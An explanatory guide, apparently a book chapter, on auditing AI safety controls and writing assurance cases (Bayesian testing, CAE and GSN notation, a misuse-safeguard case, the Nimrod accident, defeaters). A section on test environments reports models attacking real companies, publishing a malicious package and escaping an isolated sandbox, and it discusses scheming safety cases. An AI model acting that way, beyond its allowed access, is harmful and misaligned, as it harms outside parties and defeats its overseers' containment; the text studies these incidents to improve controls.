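If the auditor had started with 10 percent confidence, the result would have been only 63 percent. Unlike the figure from the rule of three, these are probabilities that the filter is good enough, and readers can see how much comes from the tests and how much from the auditor's prior opinion.

For very rare failures, though, nearly all of the auditor's final confidence comes from their opinion before testing. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in a million, and the auditor starts 90 percent confident that the rate is no more than one in ten million. After 3,000 clean tests, they would be about 90.02 percent confident that the control meets the requirement. Reaching 99 percent would take roughly 2.7 million clean tests. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993, that an assessor can be very confident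 after a feasible amount of testing only if they were nearly as confident before it.

Salako and Zhao also warn that if an assessor can't rule out dependence between tests and starts with too little confidence, a long run of successes will eventually make them less confident that the system is good enough. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the kind of belief that causes this. A bad system whose results tend to repeat could also produce a long run of successes, and the assessor has no evidence against that explanation. The test requests for the filter should therefore be as varied as possible. An auditor also can't reuse one cautious calculation for every claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the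 most pessimistic beliefs for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another.

Researchers on self-driving cars have combined these methods with gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation justifies more confidence. A chatbot developer could similarly release a new filter to a few users first. But a filter's failures are harder to notice than car crashes, because a user who gets weapons instructions from a chatbot is unlikely to report it. The developer would have to keep searching for misses during the release. Otherwise, it would be treating a lack of reported problems as a sign of safety, as the managers did at Piper Alpha.

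### Test environments that were online

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that one of its controls had not been operating. To measure how well its models can hack, Anthropic gives them a fictional company to break into and a hidden piece of information to find. The models do this without the filters that protect the public versions, so Anthropic depends on an isolated environment to keep the attacks away from real computers. In some tests built by an outside partner, Irregular, the models were told in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection.

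Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as its fictional target and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems.

The isolation would have passed a design test, since an environment with no way out would have prevented all of this, but it failed in operation. An auditor who read the prompts or interviewed the staff would have found statements that the environment was sealed. The failure would have shown up in a check, run before each evaluation, that tries to reach an outside address by every route the test machine has and passes only if every attempt fails. Running the same check on a machine known to be online would show whether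 it can detect a connection. Anthropic says that careful validation of all internet access paths, together with live monitoring of the logs, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

Reading transcripts afterwards was a much weaker check. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved break-ins. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Anthropic now wants its own staff and outside partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access.

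The July search was also incomplete because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August, while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Claude did not review the other 472 million or so, so the result depends on how well the scan detected internet access, just as the account reviews depend on the classifier.

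The research model had stopped attacking once it identified its target as real, and in July Anthropic gave this as one reason for cautious optimism. By September, Anthropic had rerun the model from points in the same transcript, and in most of the reruns the model continued attacking. It may have stopped the first time by luck, which nobody could have known from a single run.

Earlier that July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment that really was isolated, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The environment might well have passed a connection check, so finding the flaw would have required an effect test, in which a skilled attacker tries to get out. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model itself try to escape before an evaluation, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment. It suggests testing this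 at length, because some evaluations involve thousands of runs and a model needs to find a way out only once.

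## Building the assurance case

Suppose the auditor sends the chatbot's filter 300 dangerous requests and it blocks them all. The auditor concludes that the filter meets the developer's claim of blocking at least 99 percent of such requests. A critic accepts the test result but replies that it doesn't prove the claim. They disagree about whether the auditor's requests resemble the ones a determined user would try, and the test result can't settle that.

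In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the parts of an argument like this one. The *claim* is what the auditor wants others to accept, here that the filter blocks at least 99 percent of dangerous requests. The *grounds* are the facts that support the claim, here the 300 blocked requests. The *warrant* is the rule that leads from the grounds to the claim, here that the filter does about as well on users' requests as on the auditor's. A warrant often needs support, which Toulmin called *backing*. The auditor could back this one by comparing the test requests with dangerous requests that users have sent.

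People tend to leave their warrants unstated because they find them obvious. In an assurance case, the developer writes them down so that a critic can quickly find a weak one. The developer should write the case because it is making the claim. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. An auditor who drafts the case for the developer will be checking their own reasoning.

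### One argument in two notations

Engineers usually draw assurance cases as diagrams. One common notation is *Claims Arguments Evidence* (CAE), which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Claims tend to be broad near the top of the diagram and are specific enough to check at the bottom. An argument connects a claim to the smaller claims, or *subclaims*, beneath it. Evidence supports the lowest claims. A *side claim* states what else has to be true for an argument to work, much like Toulmin's warrant.

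Here is part of a case for the chatbot's account reviews in CAE:

- Claim 1: From January 1 to June 30, 2026, a trained reviewer read the conversation and recorded a decision within 24 hours of every flag.
  - Argument: Claim 1 is true if no review was missing, late or done without reading.
  - Side claim: A review can fail only by being missing, late or done without reading.
  - Claim 1.1: Every flag has a matching review.
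    - Evidence: a comparison of the classifier's 12,000 flags with the review log
  - Claim 1.2: No review came more than 24 hours after its flag.
    - Evidence: the time between flag and review for all 12,000 accounts
  - Claim 1.3: A reviewer read each conversation before deciding.
    - Evidence: the auditor's comparison of 59 randomly chosen conversations with the reviewers' notes on them

People writing an assurance case can get confused when they are free to use any kind of argument, so *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends building cases from five standard kinds, called blocks.

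| Block | What it does | Example from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Dividing failed reviews into missing, late and unread |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar | Letting a test copy of the filter stand for the public one |
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | Changing "promptly" to "within 24 hours" |
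| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Computing the share of late reviews from the logged times |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim directly to evidence | Using the log to show that every flag has a review |

The other common notation, *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Toulmin's work strongly influenced it. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines six core elements. A *goal*, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim. A *strategy*, a parallelogram, describes how smaller goals support a larger one. A *solution*, a circle, is a reference to a piece of evidence, despite its name. *Context* gives definitions and scope. An *assumption*, an oval marked A, is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A *justification*, an oval marked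 J, explains why the author chose a particular goal or strategy.

The same part of the case looks like this in GSN:

- Goal G1: From January 1 to June 30, 2026, a trained reviewer read the conversation and recorded a decision within 24 hours of every flag.
  - Context C1: The 24 hours begin when the classifier raises the flag.
  - Strategy S1: Argument over each way a review can fail
    - Assumption A1: A review can fail only by being missing, late or done without reading.
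    - Justification J1: The auditor's walkthrough turned up these three kinds of failure.
    - Goal G2: Every flag has a matching review.
      - Solution Sn1: Comparison of flags with the review log
    - Goal G3: No review came more than 24 hours after its flag.
      - Solution Sn2: Times between flag and review
    - Goal G4: A reviewer read each conversation before deciding.
      - Solution Sn3: Comparison of 59 conversations with reviewers' notes

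In the diagram, a solid arrowhead means "supported by" and a hollow one means "in the context of". No goal may support itself, even through a chain of other goals. A parent goal needs all the goals that support it, so a reader shouldn't treat G2 and G3 as backups for G4. An assumption applies to everything below the point where the author attaches it, but a justification applies only to that point. A hollow diamond under a goal means the author has not yet developed the argument for that goal.

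GSN is better at keeping definitions and assumptions apart from the main argument, which should help in a long case with many authors. CAE is easier to learn, and Goemans and colleagues chose it for that reason. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes a simplified form of GSN called a claim tree. For an auditor, the most useful difference is that CAE treats the doubtful statement about how reviews can fail as a claim, so a reader will expect evidence for it, while in GSN the author may label it an assumption and give no evidence.

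A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument. SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

### From the top claim to the evidence

SCSC's method for building a case has six steps. The author identifies the goals, defines the basis on which they are stated, chooses a strategy, defines the basis for that strategy, elaborates the strategy and identifies solutions. In practice, the author repeats most of these steps at each level until the claims are small enough to check.

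The top claim, which the auditor and developer have already agreed on, is that the weapons filter blocked at least 99 percent of dangerous requests from January to June. Details such as the classifier version and the languages covered go into the context.

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 that left important parts of its claim undefined. The company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the case. It didn't define "severe harm", so they had to adopt their own definition: a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools and long-term memory. They also couldn't tell whether "internal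 deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Gmail and Android. The scope of deployment matters because test results that are adequate for a model used by a few researchers might be far too weak for one that can change Android.

Next, the developer breaks the claim into subclaims. The auditor tested the filter in July, but the claim covers January to June, so the developer might use three: the filter ran throughout the period, its settings were the same as in July, and with those settings it blocks at least 99 percent of dangerous requests in each language.

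The author then has to justify each breakdown. Dividing the claim by language is sound, because a filter that blocks at least 99 percent in every language must block at least 99 percent overall. Dividing a risk by product is less straightforward, because small chances add up. Every product could have an acceptable risk while the company as a whole did not. Goemans and colleagues include a side claim to cover this problem when they divide a model's overall risk into cyberattacks, weapons and other kinds.

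When the claims are specific enough, the author attaches evidence to the lowest ones. It helps to separate the recorded result from what the author infers from it. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a system that "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way, so they change the claim to N successes in a row with no other failures. For the filter, the claim should be that it blocked all 300 requests the auditor sent, and that the auditor made no other attempts. Getting from that result to the 99 percent claim needs a separate argument, with its own side claim about how the auditor chose the requests.

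Finally, the author records the assumptions, for example that nobody can reach the public chatbot's model without going through the filter. Auditors should test any assumption that is easy to test. For the rest, the author should state what would make each one false, so that somebody notices if it happens.

Authors can also work upwards from evidence they already have, and SCSC provides steps for this. They write down what each piece of evidence shows, look for a larger claim that it supports, and then check the argument from the top. This suits a developer who already has many test reports, but it can easily produce a top claim that fits those reports and doesn't address the danger.

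### Side claims and deductive steps

A step in an argument is *deductive* if the parent claim must be true whenever the subclaims are, and *inductive* if the subclaims only make it likely.

The chatbot argument is not deductive, because its three subclaims do not establish that a trained reviewer did the work, as Claim 1 requires. If a temporary worker with no training read every conversation carefully and recorded each decision within an hour, all three subclaims would be true but Claim 1 would be false. The side claim is therefore wrong. The developer can repair the argument by adding a fourth subclaim, that everyone who reviewed accounts had completed the training, and attaching the training records.

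Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to look for holes like this at every step. They advise making arguments "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Their example is the claim that a test process is sound. Three subclaims support it: the *oracle* (whatever judges whether each result is right) is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software tested is the software people will use. Together these only suggest that the process is sound. Adding a side claim that nothing else could make the process unsound makes the step deductive, but the side claim then needs evidence too.

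Early in a project there may be no evidence to support a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim that reads "something missing here" and leaving it unsupported. Work can then continue, and everyone who opens the case can see the gap.

This method doesn't remove doubt, but moves it from the reasoning, where a reader might overlook it, into a sentence that the reader can dispute. A side claim such as "we have identified every hazard" is easy to write and may be impossible to prove, yet it makes the whole argument look like a proof. An auditor who is short of time should probably read the side claims first.

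The side claims in Goemans and colleagues' template vary a good deal in quality. One is that conventional and novel cyberattacks together cover all attacks. This is true by definition, but only because "novel" includes everything nobody has thought of, so the claim about novel attacks becomes the hard one to support. Goemans and colleagues also name two reasons why testers might underestimate a model's abilities, and they openly assume, without support, that there are no other important ones.

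Even with perfect reasoning, the lowest claims still depend on evidence. In the chatbot argument, Claim 1.3 is stronger than its evidence allows. A sample of 59 conversations, none of which went unread, shows only with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of all conversations went unread.

### A worked case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete argument for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer can't argue that the assistant lacks the ability, so it has to argue that the safeguards keep the risk low. These safeguards include training the assistant to refuse, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and daily updates.

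The top claim is that the assistant does not increase a certain class of risk above a threshold, T. The measure could be expected deaths or financial damage per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could raise this risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from that route stays below T.
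- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

Most of the detail is under the claim about policies. This claim depends on the developer correcting problems within a month, the tests not underestimating the risk over the coming month, and the current risk estimate being below T.

Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and hired testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of fulfilled requests against the hours spent. Constant bans would interrupt the testers and make the results erratic, so the developer lets them continue and adds time to their totals, based on a separate test of how much a ban slows people down.

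An *uplift model* then turns time into risk. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates R with no assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, the risk that the assistant adds:

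U = R(safeguarded) − R(none)

The safeguards affect only *p(t)*. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day to an assistant without safeguards, then *r* requests take *r/Q* days. The safeguards add a delay, E(r), so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

p(safeguarded) at time r/Q + E(r) = p(unprotected) at time r/Q

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion in damage. A novice has a 2 percent chance of success after 200 answered requests and no chance before that. At five requests a day, this takes 40 days, and half of all novices would persist that long. Without safeguards, the expected damage is 20 × 0.5 × 0.02 × $1 billion, or $200 million a year. If the safeguards add 50 days and only 10 percent of novices would persist for 90 days, the expected damage falls to $40 million. If $10 million of that would have happened without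 the assistant, the uplift is $30 million. This is below a T of $50 million, so the developer may release the assistant.

But if 25 percent of novices would persist for 90 days, the uplift is $90 million and the case fails. Testing the safeguards can't show how patient novices are, so the developer has to ask experts. Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally better than no model. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them.

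The developer promises to correct dangerous deployments within one month, by restricting access if necessary. To check whether that is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In the simulation, novices already partway through an attempt progressed faster, and those who started later were no longer slowed down by the safeguards. The yearly rate of harm took three months to rise above T, so a one-month response would be in time.

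The developer may have less than two months to spare, because the three months begin when the safeguards fail, whereas the promised month begins when the developer identifies the rising risk. If the developer takes ten weeks to notice, a one-month response comes too late. Under a footnote, the month includes the time to notice, but the wording of the claim leaves that time out. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, and the three months come from example settings. They accept that a month would be far too slow if a user could cause large-scale harm within days.

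The table shows what supports each of the main claims.

| Claim | Support in the example | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Only one route to harm matters | Experts' assessment of tests of the assistant's abilities | Tests and expert judgement |
| The developer will correct problems within a month | The developer's own policy | Promise |
| The test requests represent what novices would ask | Experts' assessment | Expert judgement |
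| The safeguards in the tests are a cautious stand-in for the real ones | A description of the one difference, and experts' view of it | Expert judgement |
| The testers are more capable than novices and have good reason to try hard | The developer's account of its hiring, pay and instructions | Developer's statement, which an auditor can check |
| The assistant behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasoning about why it would not behave differently, partly from published research | Expert judgement |
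| The estimate allows properly for account bans | A separate test, which experts adjust | Test and expert judgement |
| The uplift model does not underestimate the current risk | Experts' assessment | Expert judgement |
| The simulation covers the worst case | A simulation whose assumptions experts consider cautious | Expert judgement |
| The current estimate is below T | The testers' results, after the uplift model | Test and expert judgement |
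| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's commitments, and a view that no outsider is likely to remove them | Promise and expert judgement |

None of these claims rests on tests alone, although the curve from real testers and the figure for annual risk could give that impression. The one-month claim has the weakest support, because the only evidence that the developer will keep its promise is the policy that contains it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before release, so an auditor could ask for any records of those drills. The auditor could also check how long earlier fixes took and who has the authority to cut off access outside working hours.

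### Templates and their use

A *template* is a ready-made argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. It saves work and reminds authors of claims they might forget. The main AI templates start from quite different questions.

Goemans and colleagues' template is for arguing that a model can't do serious harm even without safeguards (an *inability argument*). Its claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests at least the easiest. For example, the developer might test whether the model could help a technical non-expert find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice can. If the model fails at that, it is unlikely to enable anything harder. The tests use puzzles in which the solver must find text hidden in a practice system. The template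 also includes side claims that the puzzles are a good guide to real attacks and that the testers got the model's best performance.

An inability argument was reasonable for many models in 2024, but a developer could hardly use one for Claude Opus 4.7 after that model broke into a real company. As models improve, developers have to rely instead on arguments about safeguards, which depend more on people keeping promises. In their template, Goemans and colleagues state the limit on risk in words because they think nobody can yet measure such risks reliably against a number, whereas the misuse case needs a number for its limit, T.

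Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), at the University of York, start with the setting where people will use the AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (short for balanced, integrated and grounded) has four connected parts. An ethics argument covers who benefits and who bears the risk. A system argument covers the surrounding equipment, staff and procedures. Below these are two arguments about the AI models themselves, one for models with a specific purpose and one for general-purpose models.

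One of their examples is a satellite that detects wildfires. Its purpose is clear, so its safety requirements can be precise: find 95 percent of active fires in the area, locate each within 200 metres, and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. Nobody can write requirements this precise for a general-purpose chatbot. But the approach would still cover matters that a test of the filter leaves out, such as whether the developer employs enough reviewers and whether a junior reviewer feels able to suspend an important customer.

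In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute has used safety cases mainly as a research tool. It explained in *Safety cases at AISI* (August 2024) that nobody could yet write full cases for models much more advanced than those of the time. It would write sketches instead, guessing at details where necessary, to find out which research was missing. Its researchers helped to write both the cyber template and the misuse example. In February 2025, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues presented safety cases as a way to put the plans in developers' safety frameworks into action, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*

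Developers have moved more slowly. Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind's case as unusually explicit about its reasoning, but they couldn't tell whether it had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. So an auditor who asked a developer for its safety case in autumn 2026 might well have received a collection of documents with no complete argument connecting them.

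### The dispute over established practice

Some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, noting that papers proposing safety cases for frontier AI justify the idea by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If the papers drop the methods those industries use, that record is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

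Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In older industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The AI versions mostly assess whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and they do so by testing it. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. For an AI model, similar decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that makes its reasoning harder to read.

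They also find that the arguments rest on too little ordinary risk management. A safety engineer would list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, eliminate or reduce what they can, and record who accepted the remaining risks and why. British regulation generally expects companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further effort would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

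One of their objections is that the cyber template connects its claim about novel attacks directly to three pieces of evidence, with no argument in between. GSN notation allows such a link, but here it leaves a gap. The evidence consists of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. An argument would have to explain why these would work before a new kind of attack did serious damage. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that harm could come faster than the developer's response, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

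Feakins and colleagues offer their own example in GSN. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide it into two hazardous events, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people to make weapons, and list controls for each during development, during deployment and afterwards. This covers more of a model's life than the cyber template does. The two hazards are only meant as examples, and they are far too few to support such a broad goal. A finished case would need the same kind of claim about completeness that the AI researchers have struggled to support.

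The researchers they criticise do not seem to have replied directly, but several had already explained their position. Goemans and colleagues wrote that the older safety case literature provides only a basic method, and that this does not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI. They thought a full case covering all risks across a system's life was not yet feasible. The AI Security Institute was unsure how much formal structure would help, because most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), one of the criticised papers, includes an early sketch of an inability argument and says that such a case might be neither sufficient nor sound, even for near-term systems.

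That answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of incompleteness. Although a sketch can leave out the development process, a developer has to include it in the finished case it relies on to release a model. The misuse example partly meets the criticism, since its developer keeps testing and responding for as long as the assistant is in use, but the example includes little about how the developer built the model.

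The AI researchers have a stronger case when the claim is about the model itself. An engine designer can usually explain why a part will hold, so the design records are good evidence. Nobody can yet explain a large model's behaviour that well, so even careful records of its training would support weaker conclusions. But most of the controls around the model, such as a review queue, a list of people with access to the weights or an isolated test network, are ordinary systems that fail in familiar ways. Safety engineers have decades of experience with systems like these, and a developer has little reason not to use it.

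## Looking for what would defeat the case

The chatbot developer's staff write the assurance case for their own filter, and they know which conclusion they need. They will naturally collect the test reports in which the filter did well, and they have much less reason to search user complaints for dangerous requests that got through. Psychologists call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs and overlook the rest.

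Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, connects the bias with two other common faults. Companies often start the case after finishing the system, and often treat it as a document they have to produce. Both faults make the bias worse. If a developer starts its case a week before release, it can't easily redesign the filter, so anyone who finds a serious problem will be under pressure to explain it away.

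Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some objections to safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that writing a case free of it is extremely difficult or even impossible. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. An auditor has the same limitation, so besides looking for flaws in the finished case, the auditor should find out whether the developer looked for them while they were still easy to fix.

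### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and wrote its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave explains that the fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

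BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft wrote its safety case between 2001 and 2005 and concluded that the aircraft was safe. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the inquiry's executive summary, which describes the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

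Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. BAE's predecessor had fitted the permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989, so roughly half of those 30 years provided no evidence about the danger of that equipment. The aircraft were also getting older, and the air force was using them more heavily.

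BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

The ministry's team, which was the customer, put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and signed off BAE's work without reading the reports carefully. It then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable" on a basis that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate.

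QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to be the independent adviser. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Three organisations had now accepted the safety case without properly assessing H73.

There had been plenty of warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to see the leaks as normal. In 1998, an internal report warned that shrinking resources and an ageing fleet could threaten safety. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, part of the same system of hot pipes ruptured on another Nimrod. The people most likely to know about such problems had no part in writing the safety case. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, nobody at the Nimrods' home base was involved,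 and very few people there knew the safety case existed.

The hazards BAE left open were a serious fault in the safety case, regardless of what caused this fire. BAE responded to the inquiry by saying, "The cause of the accident will never finally be determined," as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports. Investigators did have to cut short their work at the crash site because of enemy forces nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared.

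An auditor with no knowledge of aircraft could have found the largest gap by counting the hazards marked "Open". Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process and neglect the substance. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The new name may help a little, but it would not have prevented QinetiQ's failure to read the reports.

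### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the claim is false. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true.

The chatbot developer claims that a trained reviewer dealt with every flagged account within 24 hours. Suppose the auditor finds an account that the classifier flagged on Friday and nobody opened until Monday. This is a rebutting defeater, because the claim covers every account.

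The developer also claims that its filter blocked at least 99 percent of dangerous requests in every language the chatbot supports. If all 300 of the auditor's test requests were in English, that is an undercutting defeater. The filter may work just as well in Portuguese, but the test gives little reason to think so.

The auditor can often repair an undercut argument by getting better evidence, in this case by sending requests in the other languages. But more evidence of punctual reviews can't restore the claim about "every" account. The developer would have to show that the defeater is wrong. Perhaps the review system was down that weekend and a reviewer recorded the decision on paper on Saturday. The auditor would then have to decide whether that record is genuine.

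Asking whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false helps to find undercutting defeaters. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers had checked the oracle, which judges the test results, only against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, that check doesn't show how well the oracle judges results against the new ones.

### Methods of searching

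Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed *eliminative argumentation*, which builds a case around doubts about its claims. The author states a claim, lists the reasons it might be false or unsupported, and tries to eliminate each one. Confidence is supposed to come from removing these doubts, so evidence is useful only if it removes one.

For the filter, the list might begin like this:

- The filter blocked at least 99 percent of dangerous requests, unless it was off for part of the period.
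- The filter blocked at least 99 percent of dangerous requests, unless its settings were weaker before the July test.
- The filter blocked at least 99 percent of dangerous requests, unless real users sent harder requests than the auditor did.

A complete history of the filter's settings might eliminate the doubt about settings, but only if engineers couldn't change them without leaving a record. Whether they could is a new doubt that needs its own evidence. Another 300 requests like the auditor's original ones would not eliminate any doubt on this list, though they would make the test report look more impressive.

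The method depends on the quality of the list of doubts. A team that thinks of 20 doubts and eliminates 17 has probably learned much more about its filter than a team that thinks of three easy ones and eliminates them all, even though the second team will seem to have a better case.

Hawkins wants developers to look for challenges each time they add a level to the argument, and uses an insulin pump as an example. The pump's hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developer asks what could be wrong with the argument so far, and suggests that the log may be incomplete. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients could be allergic to the materials, so the developer adds that hazard to the log and a new claim to the argument.

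A developer that raises doubts about its own case also decides whether to dismiss them. In the pump example, one doubt is that a user might modify the pump. The developer dismisses it because its staff don't believe there is a credible way to do this, and their own testing supports that view. They may well be right, but an auditor should ask to see the tests or have an independent person try to modify a pump.

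A *counter-case* is an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. A separate team is best placed to write it, since the developer's staff would find it hard to argue wholeheartedly against their own work. For the filter, the team would try to prove that more than 1 percent of dangerous requests got through. It might look for outages, languages in which the filter performs badly, and products that reach the model without passing through the filter. The team needs the same access as the people who wrote the original case, including access to evidence they left out. It may find good reasons to doubt the original claim even if it can't prove the opposite.

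Reviewers can also check the reasoning against a list of common fallacies. Greenwell and three co-authors published one for safety arguments in 2006. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its 18 types, which fall into three groups: irrelevant reasons, unacceptable premises and insufficient evidence. Six of these types could easily appear in the chatbot developer's case.

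| Fallacy | Example from the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Arguing from ignorance | Nobody has reported getting weapons instructions, so nobody has got any. |
| Arguing in a circle | The filter catches every dangerous request, because a request counts as dangerous only if the filter catches it. |
| Composition (what is true of the parts is true of the whole) | The filter judges each message correctly, so it judges whole conversations correctly. |
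| Faulty analogy | The filter worked with last year's model, so it will work with this year's. |
| Pseudo-precision | The filter blocked 99.02 percent of test requests, so it meets the 99 percent threshold. |
| Confusing a necessary condition with a sufficient one | Reviewers need training to make good decisions. They have all had it, so their decisions are good. |

The managers at Piper Alpha argued from ignorance when they took a lack of reported problems as proof that the permits worked.

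The types of fallacy can be hard to tell apart. Gohar and colleagues illustrate the gambler's fallacy with a drone that somebody considers safe because it has completed 100 flights without trouble. But the gambler's fallacy is the belief that past results change the odds of an independent event, such as the next spin of a roulette wheel. A hundred good flights are evidence about a drone, though not enough to prove it safe, so the example fits better under hasty generalisation. The label a reviewer chooses matters little as long as they notice the flaw.

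Reviewers also can't tell from a checklist of fallacies whether a well-reasoned argument starts from a false statement. A checklist might have led someone to question the use of the Nimrod's 30 years of safe flying as evidence of safety, but someone had to open BAE's reports to discover the state of H73.

### Recording what happened to each doubt

Each doubt needs an outcome. The developer may answer it with evidence, fix the system, or accept it as a *residual doubt*, one that has survived examination and that somebody has openly accepted. For the chatbot, part of the record might look like this:

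| Doubt | What happened | Outcome |
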